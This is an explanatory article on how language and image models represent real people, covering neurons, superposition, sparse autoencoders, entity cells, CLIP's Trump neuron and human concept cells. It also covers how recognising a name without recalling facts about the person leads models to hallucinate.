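# How large AI models represent real people and politicians

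## How a language model holds information about a person

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models on large collections of text, much of it about real people, so a trained model can often answer a question about a politician or an athlete without looking anything up. Image models learn what people look like from captioned pictures. Regulators want to know whether the model itself contains personal data, courts have to decide who is responsible for a false accusation in a chatbot's reply, and political scientists ask whether models treat politicians from different parties alike. The answers depend partly on how a model holds information about a person and how it gets from the person's name to a statement about them.

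### From a name to a fact

Edda Marwick, an invented person, was born in Leeds, trained as a vet, and later became a government minister whom the newspapers covered for years. A user types "Edda Marwick was born in the city of", and the model continues with "Leeds".

Before the model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer name is split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Edda Marwick might become "Ed", "da", "Mar" and "wick". The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The starting vector for "Mar" is the same whether the name is Marwick or Marlowe. At this point, the model's activity contains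 almost no information about the minister.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer two components, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), compute something and add it to every token's vector:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the vector is a running total of everything added so far, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and writes to it, but the stream itself does no processing. Whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

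Attention moves information between tokens. In these models a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so "wick" is the first position where the whole name is available. Attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention layer, copy information from "Ed", "da" and "Mar" into the vector at "wick". The model's representation of the person forms at the end of the name, where researchers usually look for it.

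The MLP works on one token's vector at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron pairs two vectors: one detects a pattern in the residual stream, the other is what the neuron writes back. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) has a compact formula for this:

MLP output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ, where hᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the MLP's input vector and kᵢ is the detector of neuron i. The product x · kᵢ is large when the two match, and the function σ damps weak matches. The result, hᵢ, is the neuron's activity, a single number that sets how much of the neuron's output vector vᵢ is added to the residual stream. A neuron whose detector matched "Edda" and "Marwick" together could add one vector that carries "politician", "vet" and "Leeds". Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes the same sequence for Michael Jordan. The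 MLP first merges the two names into one feature, which then triggers associations such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Beckmann presents this as an idealised case, with one neuron per feature. Some models do seem to have such neurons, which Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) call entity cells in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, but features usually don't correspond so neatly to single neurons.

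The vector at "wick" now holds a lot of information about Marwick, but the model still has to select her birthplace. Geva and colleagues describe three steps. Early MLPs enrich the vector at the last token of the name. Information about the relation, expressed by "was born in the city of", passes to the final token of the sentence. Attention heads at that final token then use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the enriched vector. The model converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Leeds" gets the highest probability.

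Researchers disagree about which of these components stores the fact. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) describes one hypothesis that factual knowledge is stored mainly in MLP neurons and a rival hypothesis that attention plays the larger part. In the account by Geva and colleagues, both play a role, because the attention heads that extract an attribute often store links between subjects and attributes in their weights.

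Some recent models also store information in a third place, a lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary model spends several early layers piecing together a familiar name, which amounts to rebuilding a lookup table every time. The paper introduces a table called Engram, in which the last few tokens serve as a key to fetch a ready-made vector. A gate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that vector enters the residual stream, and it moves towards zero if the vector clashes with the context. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next both have such tables, and *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Searching only the neurons of such a model could therefore miss part of what it stores about Marwick.

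A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same whether or not anyone asks about Marwick. A representation of her, meaning a pattern of activity that carries information about her, exists only while the model is processing text that brings her up. Beckmann compares the weights to a standing disposition and the activity to a belief that is active at the moment. An association in the weights can be wrong, and the model recalls it in the same way as a correct one.

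### Neurons, directions and superposition

Most neurons in language models respond to more than one thing. A single neuron may respond to a minister's name, a type of bridge and a line of computer code, so a researcher can't check whether Marwick is in the model just by listing what each neuron stands for. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

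Researchers start from the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's activity. The activity at one token is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. On this view, "Marwick" is a particular mixture of those numbers, or an arrow in that space. The further the activity extends along the arrow, the more strongly the concept is present. When several concepts are present, their arrows add up. A neuron is a special case, an arrow along a single axis. Researchers use "feature" to mean a neuron or any other direction that tracks one recognisable thing.

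A space of a thousand dimensions can hold only a thousand arrows at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The concepts they represent then interfere slightly with one another. Suppose the arrows for Marwick and a jazz drummer each have length 1 and overlap by 0.1. When Marwick is present with strength 5, a reading along the drummer's arrow gives 0.5. A neuron that ignores anything below 1 filters this out. The small errors add up to a problem when many overlapping concepts are active at once, but this rarely happens if each concept is rare. Individual people are rare in this sense, because almost any given sentence mentions very few of them.

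Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, but people often use the two terms interchangeably. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* tries to clear up this confusion. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons have enough room to represent two concepts separately, but each neuron will still respond to both concepts if the concepts lie diagonally across the pair.

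Researchers have not settled how widely models represent concepts as directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, distinguishes a weak claim, that models represent some concepts as directions, from a strong claim, that they represent all concepts this way. The weak claim has considerable support, but the strong one is false for some models, so we can't assume that a model represents a given person as a direction.

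### Four tools for looking inside

A **probe** is a simple predictor that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activity. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) uses the common linear form, predicted value = θ · x, where x is the activity and θ is a list of coefficients. To test whether a model holds information about politicians' ideology, a researcher records the activity for many politicians whose ideology is known, fits θ on some of them and tests it on the others. If the predictions are good, θ is a direction for ideology. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

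A **sparse autoencoder** can find features without researchers choosing the concepts in advance, as they must with a probe. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a very large set of features while keeping nearly all of them at zero at any one time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) stresses that this is efficient, because one round of training yields millions of features, whereas a probe may need its own dataset for each concept. A sparse autoencoder can find a feature for Marwick that nobody had predicted, but if it does not find one, the model may still have one. The rebuilt activity never quite matches the original, and the features found depend on the size of the set and on the text that the researchers used.

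Unlike these two tools, **ablation** interferes with the model. The researcher sets a feature's activity to zero, or reverses its sign, and checks what the model can no longer do. If the model then fails on questions about Marwick but answers as before about other ministers, the feature matters for her in particular. Ablation can show that an answer depends on a component, but not that the component stores the fact. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares this to changing a highway sign, which sends drivers somewhere else even though the sign does not contain the city.

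In **steering**, the researcher adds a direction to the model's activity, or strengthens one already present, and reads what the model writes: new activity = old activity + α × direction, where α is the size of the push. Steering can show that a direction can change the output, but not, by itself, that the change came from the meaning on the direction's label, because a push along an unrelated direction might have had a similar effect. *SteerCheck* (2026) and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore both call for control directions, such as one of the same length or one derived from examples with shuffled labels. The effect also varies with the prompt, the concept and the model, so a single striking demonstration is weak evidence.

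### Memorisation, inference and hallucination

A model writes three sentences about Marwick: that she was born in Leeds, that she is British, and that a court convicted her of fraud in 2014. The sentences may sound equally confident but have quite different origins.

A model has memorised a person's birthplace if it can produce it because it was in the training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) separates verbatim memorisation, in which the model reproduces a training text exactly, from factual memorisation, in which it can restate the content in new words. Factual memorisation usually matters more for claims about people.

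The model could have inferred the nationality. Even a model with no information on Marwick could guess it from the surname, the language of the question or the mention of Leeds. Inference works only where there are patterns, and many facts about a person follow none. For example, no rule derives a date of birth from a name. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) builds on this distinction between what reusable rules can supply and the rest, which the model has to memorise.

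If nothing in the training data or the prompt supports the conviction, it is a hallucination, and the model has produced the kind of sentence that often follows a minister's name.

Where a claim comes from does not determine whether it is true. A model can memorise a libel from a newspaper, an inference from a sound rule can be wrong about an individual, and a hallucinated birthplace can be right by luck. The line between inference and hallucination is also not always sharp, because cues vary in strength. A surname may make one nationality somewhat more likely, but that does not justify a model stating the nationality as fact. It can be impossible to tell from the output alone whether a model memorised, inferred or hallucinated a claim, and *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this gets harder as models get better at reasoning, because they can work out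 more of what they have never read. The most direct check is to search the training data for the claim, where the developer has made that possible.

### The weights and the product around them

Most people use a language model only through a product, in which other software decides what text the model receives and what happens to the text it writes. The operator puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before each conversation. The product may run a web search and add the results to the model's input. It may also keep a "memory", which *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) defines as pieces of a user's earlier messages that the system brings back as context. This memory is separate from the model's weights. Filters may block a question or an answer.

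The fraud claim about Marwick could therefore have come from a web page in the search results, a confusion in the model's weights, or an entry in the product's memory. *MemGuard* (2026) includes a procedure for tracing a false answer to retrieved text or a stored entry. One of its categories is an entry that was already a mistaken inference when the system saved it. A rough test is to ask the model the same question several times with search, memory and special instructions switched off. If the model keeps repeating the claim, the weights are the likely source.

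Which remedy can work depends on whether a false claim comes from the model's weights or from text in the prompt. Changing the weights does not correct a false web page, which the next search will fetch again. A filter on Marwick's name stops the product from showing the claim but leaves the weights unchanged. The source also matters when researchers use laboratory tools to read the model's internal activity, because both the weights and the prompt affect that activity. A probe that detects "minister" at Marwick's name may be picking up a search result from three lines earlier rather than information stored in the weights.

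### Famous people, minor figures and everyone else

So far Marwick has been a minister with years of press coverage, so the training data contains thousands of passages about her, in different words and from different angles. *Hubble* (2025), which built a set of models to study memorisation, found that repetition strongly increases it. Varied wording also helps a model use a fact to answer questions phrased in ways that weren't in its training data. *Hubble* also found that a model can memorise one fact from a document and miss another, which is a reason to expect gaps in what it holds about her.

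Models probably have gaps in their information about most minor public figures. If Marwick were a town councillor with a dozen mentions in a local paper, a model might hold her party but not her birthplace, or might confuse her with another Marwick. Information about her might also lack a separate place in the model. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, the less important features were the first to share space with others. This suggests that only famous people get a clean feature of their own, though toy networks cannot prove it for large ones. Compression adds to the gaps, because companies often store a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. In the lookup tables that Chen and colleagues examined, facts about obscure entities were the first to be lost.

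A private person may appear once in the training data, in a staff list or a court notice, or not at all. The model still processes her name. Attention combines the tokens at "wick", and the MLPs respond to whatever they can match: a woman's first name, a British-looking surname, a sentence about a birthplace. No weights tie this combination to an individual. But the last step assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, including the names of cities, and unless training has taught the model to decline, one of those cities may well get the highest probability.

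## What counts as a dedicated feature for one person

A person feature is a feature that responds mainly to one named individual. A neuron that is active on "Edda Marwick" may respond to women's names in general, to British ministers, or to any name that was common in training, and a researcher has to rule these out before calling it a person feature. Whether the model uses the feature to recall facts about her is a separate question. Four tests address most of these issues: selectivity, stability, necessity and sufficiency.

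A feature is selective if it is active for Marwick and for little else. This is hard to achieve because any one person is rare in text. Suppose Marwick comes up at one token in a million and the feature is active every time, but it is also active at one in 100,000 unrelated tokens. Over a billion tokens, it will be active 1,000 times for Marwick and about 10,000 times for something else, so only about 9% of its activations will be for her. If the unrelated activations are weak and those for Marwick are strong, counting only activations above a threshold gives a much higher percentage, so a claim about selectivity means little unless it states the threshold.

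A feature is stable if it responds to different references to the same person, such as "Edda Marwick", "E. Marwick", a misspelling, her name in Arabic script or, in a model that accepts images, her photograph. If it responds to only one spelling, it tracks a string of letters rather than a person.

Necessity and sufficiency concern what the feature does. To test necessity, the researcher ablates the feature, using questions about other people as a control. To test sufficiency, the researcher leaves out the minister's name, activates her feature and asks where "X" was born. If the model answers "Leeds", but not when the researcher activates another minister's feature instead, the feature is enough to bring up information about her. A selective and stable feature can still fail both tests, because a model may carry a signal it never uses.

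### Concept cells in the human brain

The idea of a neuron for one person comes from neuroscience. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the neuroscientists Konorski and Lettvin proposed almost simultaneously in the 1960s that single neurons or small groups of them might represent particular things. Lettvin's example was a cell that responds to the sight of one's grandmother, and such cells became known as "grandmother cells". Testing the idea required recording from single neurons in awake people, which became possible in patients with severe epilepsy.

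Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, studied eight such patients, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. The recordings came from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. In a first session, the patients saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures produced a response and, usually later the same day, showed the patients three to eight different versions of each.

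They recorded 993 units, a unit being one neuron or a few neighbours whose signals the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and each responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. Fifty-one of the 132 responded to varied pictures of the same thing, which for 38 of them was a person. One unit fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and for none of the other 80 pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in her Catwoman costume and the written words "Halle Berry", but not to other images of Catwoman.

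The researchers used a numerical criterion for selectivity. They lowered a response threshold step by step and plotted the share of Aniston pictures above it against the share of all other pictures above it. The area under the resulting curve is 1 if the unit separates Aniston from everything else perfectly, and about 0.5 if it does no better than chance. To count as selective, a unit had to score higher than it did for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. The Aniston unit scored 1.00, and the median score of the 51 units was 0.94.

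One unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The unit's activity matched what the patient thought the building was, which is some evidence that it tracked the building's identity and not just its shape.

Only eight of the 132 units responded to both pictures of a person and that person's written name. Quian Quiroga's group published a follow-up in 2009 that also tested spoken names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes the follow-up's report of a neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written or spoken name, and less strongly for Whoopi Goldberg. Some neurons in the follow-up responded to researchers whom the patients had met only a day or two earlier, so such responses in the brain aren't limited to famous people.

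Neuroscientists now call these neurons concept cells. The 2026 study *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* uses the term only for neurons that respond to exactly one of the pictures shown and also to the written name of what that picture showed. Of 314 neurons that responded to a single picture, 86 met this definition.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that every person has a neuron that responds only to them. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or objects, and the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Each session lasted about half an hour, so the researchers could test only a tiny part of what a neuron might respond to. If each neuron responded to only one thing, they would probably not have found it among fewer than a hundred pictures. They recorded the neurons without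 silencing or stimulating them, so the results show how selective and stable the responses were, but not whether the neurons are necessary or sufficient for recognizing a person.

### The Trump neuron in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues found similar neurons in CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that learned to match images with captions from the internet. They studied the half of CLIP that processes images, which can also read words in a picture. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of the character and an image of the word "spider".

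Donald Trump was the only person for whom the OpenAI team found a neuron in every CLIP model it examined. Whether a person has a dedicated neuron seems to depend partly on chance, partly on how often they appear in the training data and partly on how strongly the public reacts to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and the team thought data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

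To find out what the Trump neuron responds to, the researchers hand-sorted about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. They measured activity in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the neuron's activity normally varies. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. The neuron responded consistently to very different kinds of image of him, including photographs, caricatures and effigies. It also responded to his slogans and symbols, such as "Make America Great Again" hats, so its subject was somewhat broader than Trump himself.

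The team compared photographs of Trump and ten other well-known people, all found by searching for them giving a speech at a microphone. Photographs of Mike Pence, Trump's vice-president, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser, also activated the neuron, but less than those of Trump. Some images pushed its activity below zero, including photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Because only four of the hand-sorted images concerned black or gay rights, the researchers checked this with the first ten results of an image search for each topic. Those images reliably gave values roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. The team measured these values before the step at which the network sets negative activity to zero, so the neuron has the same effect on later parts of the model whether its value is minus five or minus one.

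CLIP represented the vast majority of the people it recognised by combining neurons, often ones for related subjects, and had no dedicated neuron for them. The combination for Pence, for example, included the Trump neuron. Goh and colleagues therefore thought of a person neuron as a landscape of associations, in which the person is "simply the tallest peak". Their measurements show what activates the Trump neuron, but not how removing it would affect CLIP.

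### Entity cells in language models

Yona and colleagues applied all four tests to language models in 2026. They searched each of seven models for entity cells, which are single neurons that respond selectively to one named entity and help the model recall facts about it. They looked for the cells of 200 popular entities, such as people, places, organisations and films, taken from a set of factual questions called PopQA.

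The search starts with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For every neuron, the team recorded the activity at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they first put all of them on a common scale:

z = (activity − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the neuron's average activity and its standard deviation over 399 generic prompts. They then gave each neuron a stability score:

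S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. For example, a neuron with z values of 10 and 12 on two prompts about Trump has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so S is 121. A neuron with values of 2 and 20 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 9, so S is about 13. The score favours neurons that respond strongly to a name regardless of the question. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate for that entity.

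The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The search covered all 28 of the model's layers, but for 99% of the entities, the candidate was in the first six. That fits the account by Geva and colleagues, in which early MLPs enrich the representation at the end of a name.

To test whether a candidate was necessary for recall, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activity by a factor that they gradually lowered from 1 to −3. They scored recall on a scale where 1.0 is the model's normal performance, using its answers about unfamiliar names as a baseline. When they multiplied the Obama cell's activity by −3, recall about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. The model still wrote fluently. The intervention substantially reduced recall about the candidate's own entity without destabilising the model for 131 of the 200 candidates,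 including 26 of the 48 labelled "person".

To test sufficiency, the team replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the activity at X to the average over many entities, which gives the model an entity but no particular one, and then activated a single entity's cell. The model passed a question if the first token of the correct answer was among its five most probable tokens. The experiment used the 109 of 262 questions that the model passed with the real name in place. Activating the right cell let it pass 69 of these (63.3%). It passed 1.8% with the average alone, and the same share with a different entity's cell activated. One neuron was usually as good as several. With the top candidate, 41 of 79 entities passed, and 42 passed when the team could use the best few.

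Most misspellings and variants of Obama's name also led the search to the same neuron. "FBI" and the agency's full name shared a neuron, and so did "Paris" written in several scripts. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions changed little, and 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron and 123 cells passed the ablation test.

### How far the entity-cell result goes

The effects were weaker in other models. The table shows how many of the 200 entities had a cell that passed the ablation test, and how many of those passed the injection test when the researchers activated up to five neurons together. The last column is the share of all 200 that passed both.

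| Model | Passed ablation | Also passed injection | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, different forms of a name led to the same neuron in only 30% to 50% of trials. Suppressing a cell in OLMo also reduced recall about the control entity, which is evidence against the cell being selective. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5, also gave noisier results. The Obama and Trump comparison was unclear there, so the team reported London and Paris instead. All seven models have seven or eight billion weights, and the largest current models have many times more. These results don't establish whether a leading commercial model has an entity cell for Obama.

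Both interventions were also stronger than their names suggest. Multiplying a neuron's activity by −3 removes its contribution and then adds three times the opposite. A strict test of necessity would set the activity to zero, but the figure of 0.123 comes from the most extreme setting. In the injection test, the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity and reported the best result. The largest strength pushed the neuron 200 times as far from its average as the real name does. A single strength fixed in advance could at most match the reported 63.3%. Because the controls scored near zero, luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

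Another weakness is that Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity to search for candidates. The search covers more than half a million neurons, nearly 19,000 in each of 28 layers, and some will give almost identical values on both prompts by chance. Their small standard deviation then gives them a high score. The ablation test should remove many of these false candidates, but for an entity that failed it, a search with more prompts might have found a better neuron.

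The formula also doesn't penalise a neuron for responding to other entities, because it compares the name with generic prompts, not with other names. In the team's full list, Madrid has the same top neuron as the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy shares one with Helen of Troy, and Japan shares one with the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers took their reading at the last token. The neuron for Troy may therefore respond partly to the word "Troy", whatever the full name refers to. That can't be the whole explanation, since Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons. But Helen of Troy, the only person in these pairs, has no neuron of her own on this list, and the one she shares with Troy passed the ablation test for the city but failed it for her.

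The figure of 26 out of 48 people also needs care, because the 26 include the bare names David, Francis, Jacob, Paul and Peter, each shared by millions of people, as well as Krishna, Rama and Thor. Among American politicians, Abraham Lincoln, Thomas Jefferson, Al Gore, Obama and Trump have cells that passed, while George Washington, James Madison and George W. Bush do not. Cells passed for 54% of the people on the list, compared with 69% of the other entities. All 200 entities were popular ones, chosen so that PopQA had at least two questions about each. The study therefore did not test the method on little-known people such as town councillors.

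### Person features from sparse autoencoders

A feature for one person can be a direction spread over many neurons rather than a single neuron. Sparse autoencoders find such directions, and Anthropic used them to look for features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) reports features for Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. These features were active on the people's names, descriptions of them and relevant history. In the smallest autoencoder, 82% of the features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers, so a search through single neurons would have missed most of the features.

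The researchers examined selectivity most closely for a few features that were not about people, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus graded how well the text matched the label in about 1,000 examples per feature. The match was consistently good where the feature was strongly active, but weak activity was less specific, and for the bridge feature it included text about other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming a feature after its strongest examples, because the text is unrelated to the bridge most of the times the bridge feature is active. Both observations can be true, as the calculation about Marwick shows. The Anthropic team would reply that the largest activations have the most effect on what the model writes, so the weak ones matter less for behaviour. The weak ones still matter to anyone who wants to use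 a Thatcher feature to detect text about Thatcher.

The paper's causal evidence about a person concerns the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The researchers gave the model the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and ablated each active feature in turn. The five features whose ablation most reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" were those for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the question was about his team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered most, while those for California and Los Angeles mattered little. This is good evidence that the Bryant feature contributes to answers about him. But it is a single example, which the researchers call "somewhat cherry-picked", and both questions are about Bryant, so they can't show whether ablating his feature would also affect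 answers about other players. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the first prompt, which suggests that how strongly a feature responds is a poor guide to how much the answer depends on it.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its size. In that study, an autoencoder tended to have a feature for a concept once the concept appeared about once in every N tokens, where N is the number of features actually in use. By that rule, a town councillor mentioned a dozen times in ten trillion tokens of training data would need an autoencoder with almost a trillion features in use, and the largest in the study had about 12 million. The researchers derived the rule from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, so applying it to people is a guess. A model can also contain information about something for which the autoencoder has no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all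 the boroughs of London, but the team found features for only about 60% of them.

A feature labelled with a person's name may also be a product of the autoencoder used to find it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. A small autoencoder can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one with nine features can give each combination its own, so only one is active at a time. Training rewards an autoencoder for keeping few features active, so it favours the combinations even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately. When the team trained a second autoencoder on the features of a first, it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Those three labels would fit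 Max Planck just as well, so something else must single out Einstein, but much of the feature consists of things he shares with other people.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested such features by intervening on them in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences with the right one of two names, and the paper examined the ten features most selective for particular names. The right name led the wrong one by an average of 3.71 logits, the scores from which a model computes probabilities. Ablating one feature cut this lead by 0.67 on average when that feature's name was the right answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. With fifteen features ablated together, the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly, so a feature can have a specific effect without being necessary. The task only involves tracking names within a sentence, so it is indirect evidence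 about how models represent people.

*EraseSAE* (September 2026) extends the method to text-to-video models. The researchers suppressed the features for one celebrity, generated videos of that person and four others, and ran celebrity-recognition software on the results. In one set of results, the suppressed celebrity's score was 12.00, where lower means more thorough erasure. For the other four, the software's average accuracy was 58.60% on one video model and 61.50% on the other, about as good as or better than with competing methods. This is the most direct causal evidence so far that individuals have separate visual features. But the sample of five celebrities is very small, and the method reserves separate autoencoder channels for each identity, so some of the separation comes from the design rather than from the video model.

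### A person or a peak

The feature that responds most strongly to Obama can be described as a feature for Obama himself, which marks his identity and which the model uses to retrieve what it has learned about him. It can also be described as covering a range of related subjects, with the strongest response to Obama and weaker responses to his family, party and office.

CLIP fits the landscape description well. Its Trump neuron generally responds less to people the public associates less closely with him, and it helps to represent Pence. CLIP also has an Obama neuron that responds, more weakly, to Michelle Obama. The weak activity of the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the make-up of the Einstein feature also fit the description. The human neurons that responded to both Aniston and Kudrow, or to both Winfrey and Goldberg, fit it to some extent.

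The Obama cell in Qwen2.5-7B is harder to explain as one that responds most to Obama but also represents people associated with him. Trump is closely associated with Obama, since they were successive presidents of the same country and many texts mention them together. If the cell represented both men, reversing its activity should also have damaged recall about Trump, but it had almost no effect on that recall. The injection results are consistent with this, because another entity's cell almost never produced the right answer. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had reported the same comparison for Michelle Obama or Joe Biden, who are even more closely associated with Obama.

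Both descriptions can also be right about the same feature, depending on how strongly it responds. A neuron may respond weakly to a dozen related people but strongly to only one of them, and affect the model's answers mainly when it responds strongly. For most purposes, what matters is what else changes when somebody alters the feature. Removing the Trump neuron from CLIP would probably also change how the model represents Pence, while suppressing the Obama cell in Qwen2.5-7B had almost no effect on how that model handled Trump.

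For most people, nobody has found a feature of either kind. CLIP recognised many people through combinations of neurons that each had another main subject. A language model could store Marwick's birthplace in the same way, through a combination of features for ministers, vets and Yorkshire that no other person activates together. None of those features would pass the selectivity test for her, but the model might still answer "Leeds" when asked where she was born.

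## Recognising a name and knowing the facts

When a user asks where Edda Marwick was born, a chat model can recall "Leeds", guess a city or reply that it doesn't know. To choose well, it needs a signal, before it starts writing, that shows whether it can recall the fact. Research since 2024 suggests that many models have a cruder signal, which tracks whether the name is familiar. A model can usually recall facts about someone whose name is familiar, because the text that makes a name familiar also contains facts about the person. But if the name is familiar and the fact is missing, the model may make up an answer.

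Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the gap between recognising a name and knowing the facts in four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, ranging from 1.5 to 11 billion weights. The test used 42 famous Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented names. A simple measure of how concentrated the model's activity was just before it answered separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. But the smallest model didn't describe any famous athlete correctly in all five attempts, and the largest did so for only 19 of the 42. More lenient grading raised these figures to 6 and 33. When the small models failed, they usually identified the athlete correctly but added invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

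### A refusal that is on by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, produces an answer or a refusal when asked about a named person. They used the name Michael Batkin, which the model did not recognise. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "pickleball". But when a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no record of him.

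Features that are active in every chat between a user and the assistant start the refusal by switching on a group of "can't answer" features, before the name has any effect. The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a general feature for first names, then activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. The "unknown name" features also seem to come on by default whenever a name appears.

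A famous name has the opposite effect. "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to Jordan, which activate "known answer" features, and those suppress the "can't answer" features. The Jordan features also make the model more likely to say "basketball", and the word "sport" in the question makes it more likely to name a sport. Suppressing the refusal and finding the answer are therefore separate processes. If only the first works, nothing stops the model from answering without the fact it needs.

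The researchers tested this account by manipulating the features. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical". Unexpectedly, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The manipulations also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

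They also found a case where the mechanism misfired without any manipulation. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. The model had recognised Karpathy's name, couldn't recall a paper of his, and gave a well-known one from the right field instead. This is good evidence that misplaced recognition can cause a hallucination, but a single example can't show how many hallucinations arise this way.

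### The same signal in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to examine the activity at the last token of each name, and scored every feature:

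separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

The researchers reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities. To find general features, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. The highest-scoring features were in the middle layers. The top unknown-entity feature responded to a made-up player, Wilson Brown, and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

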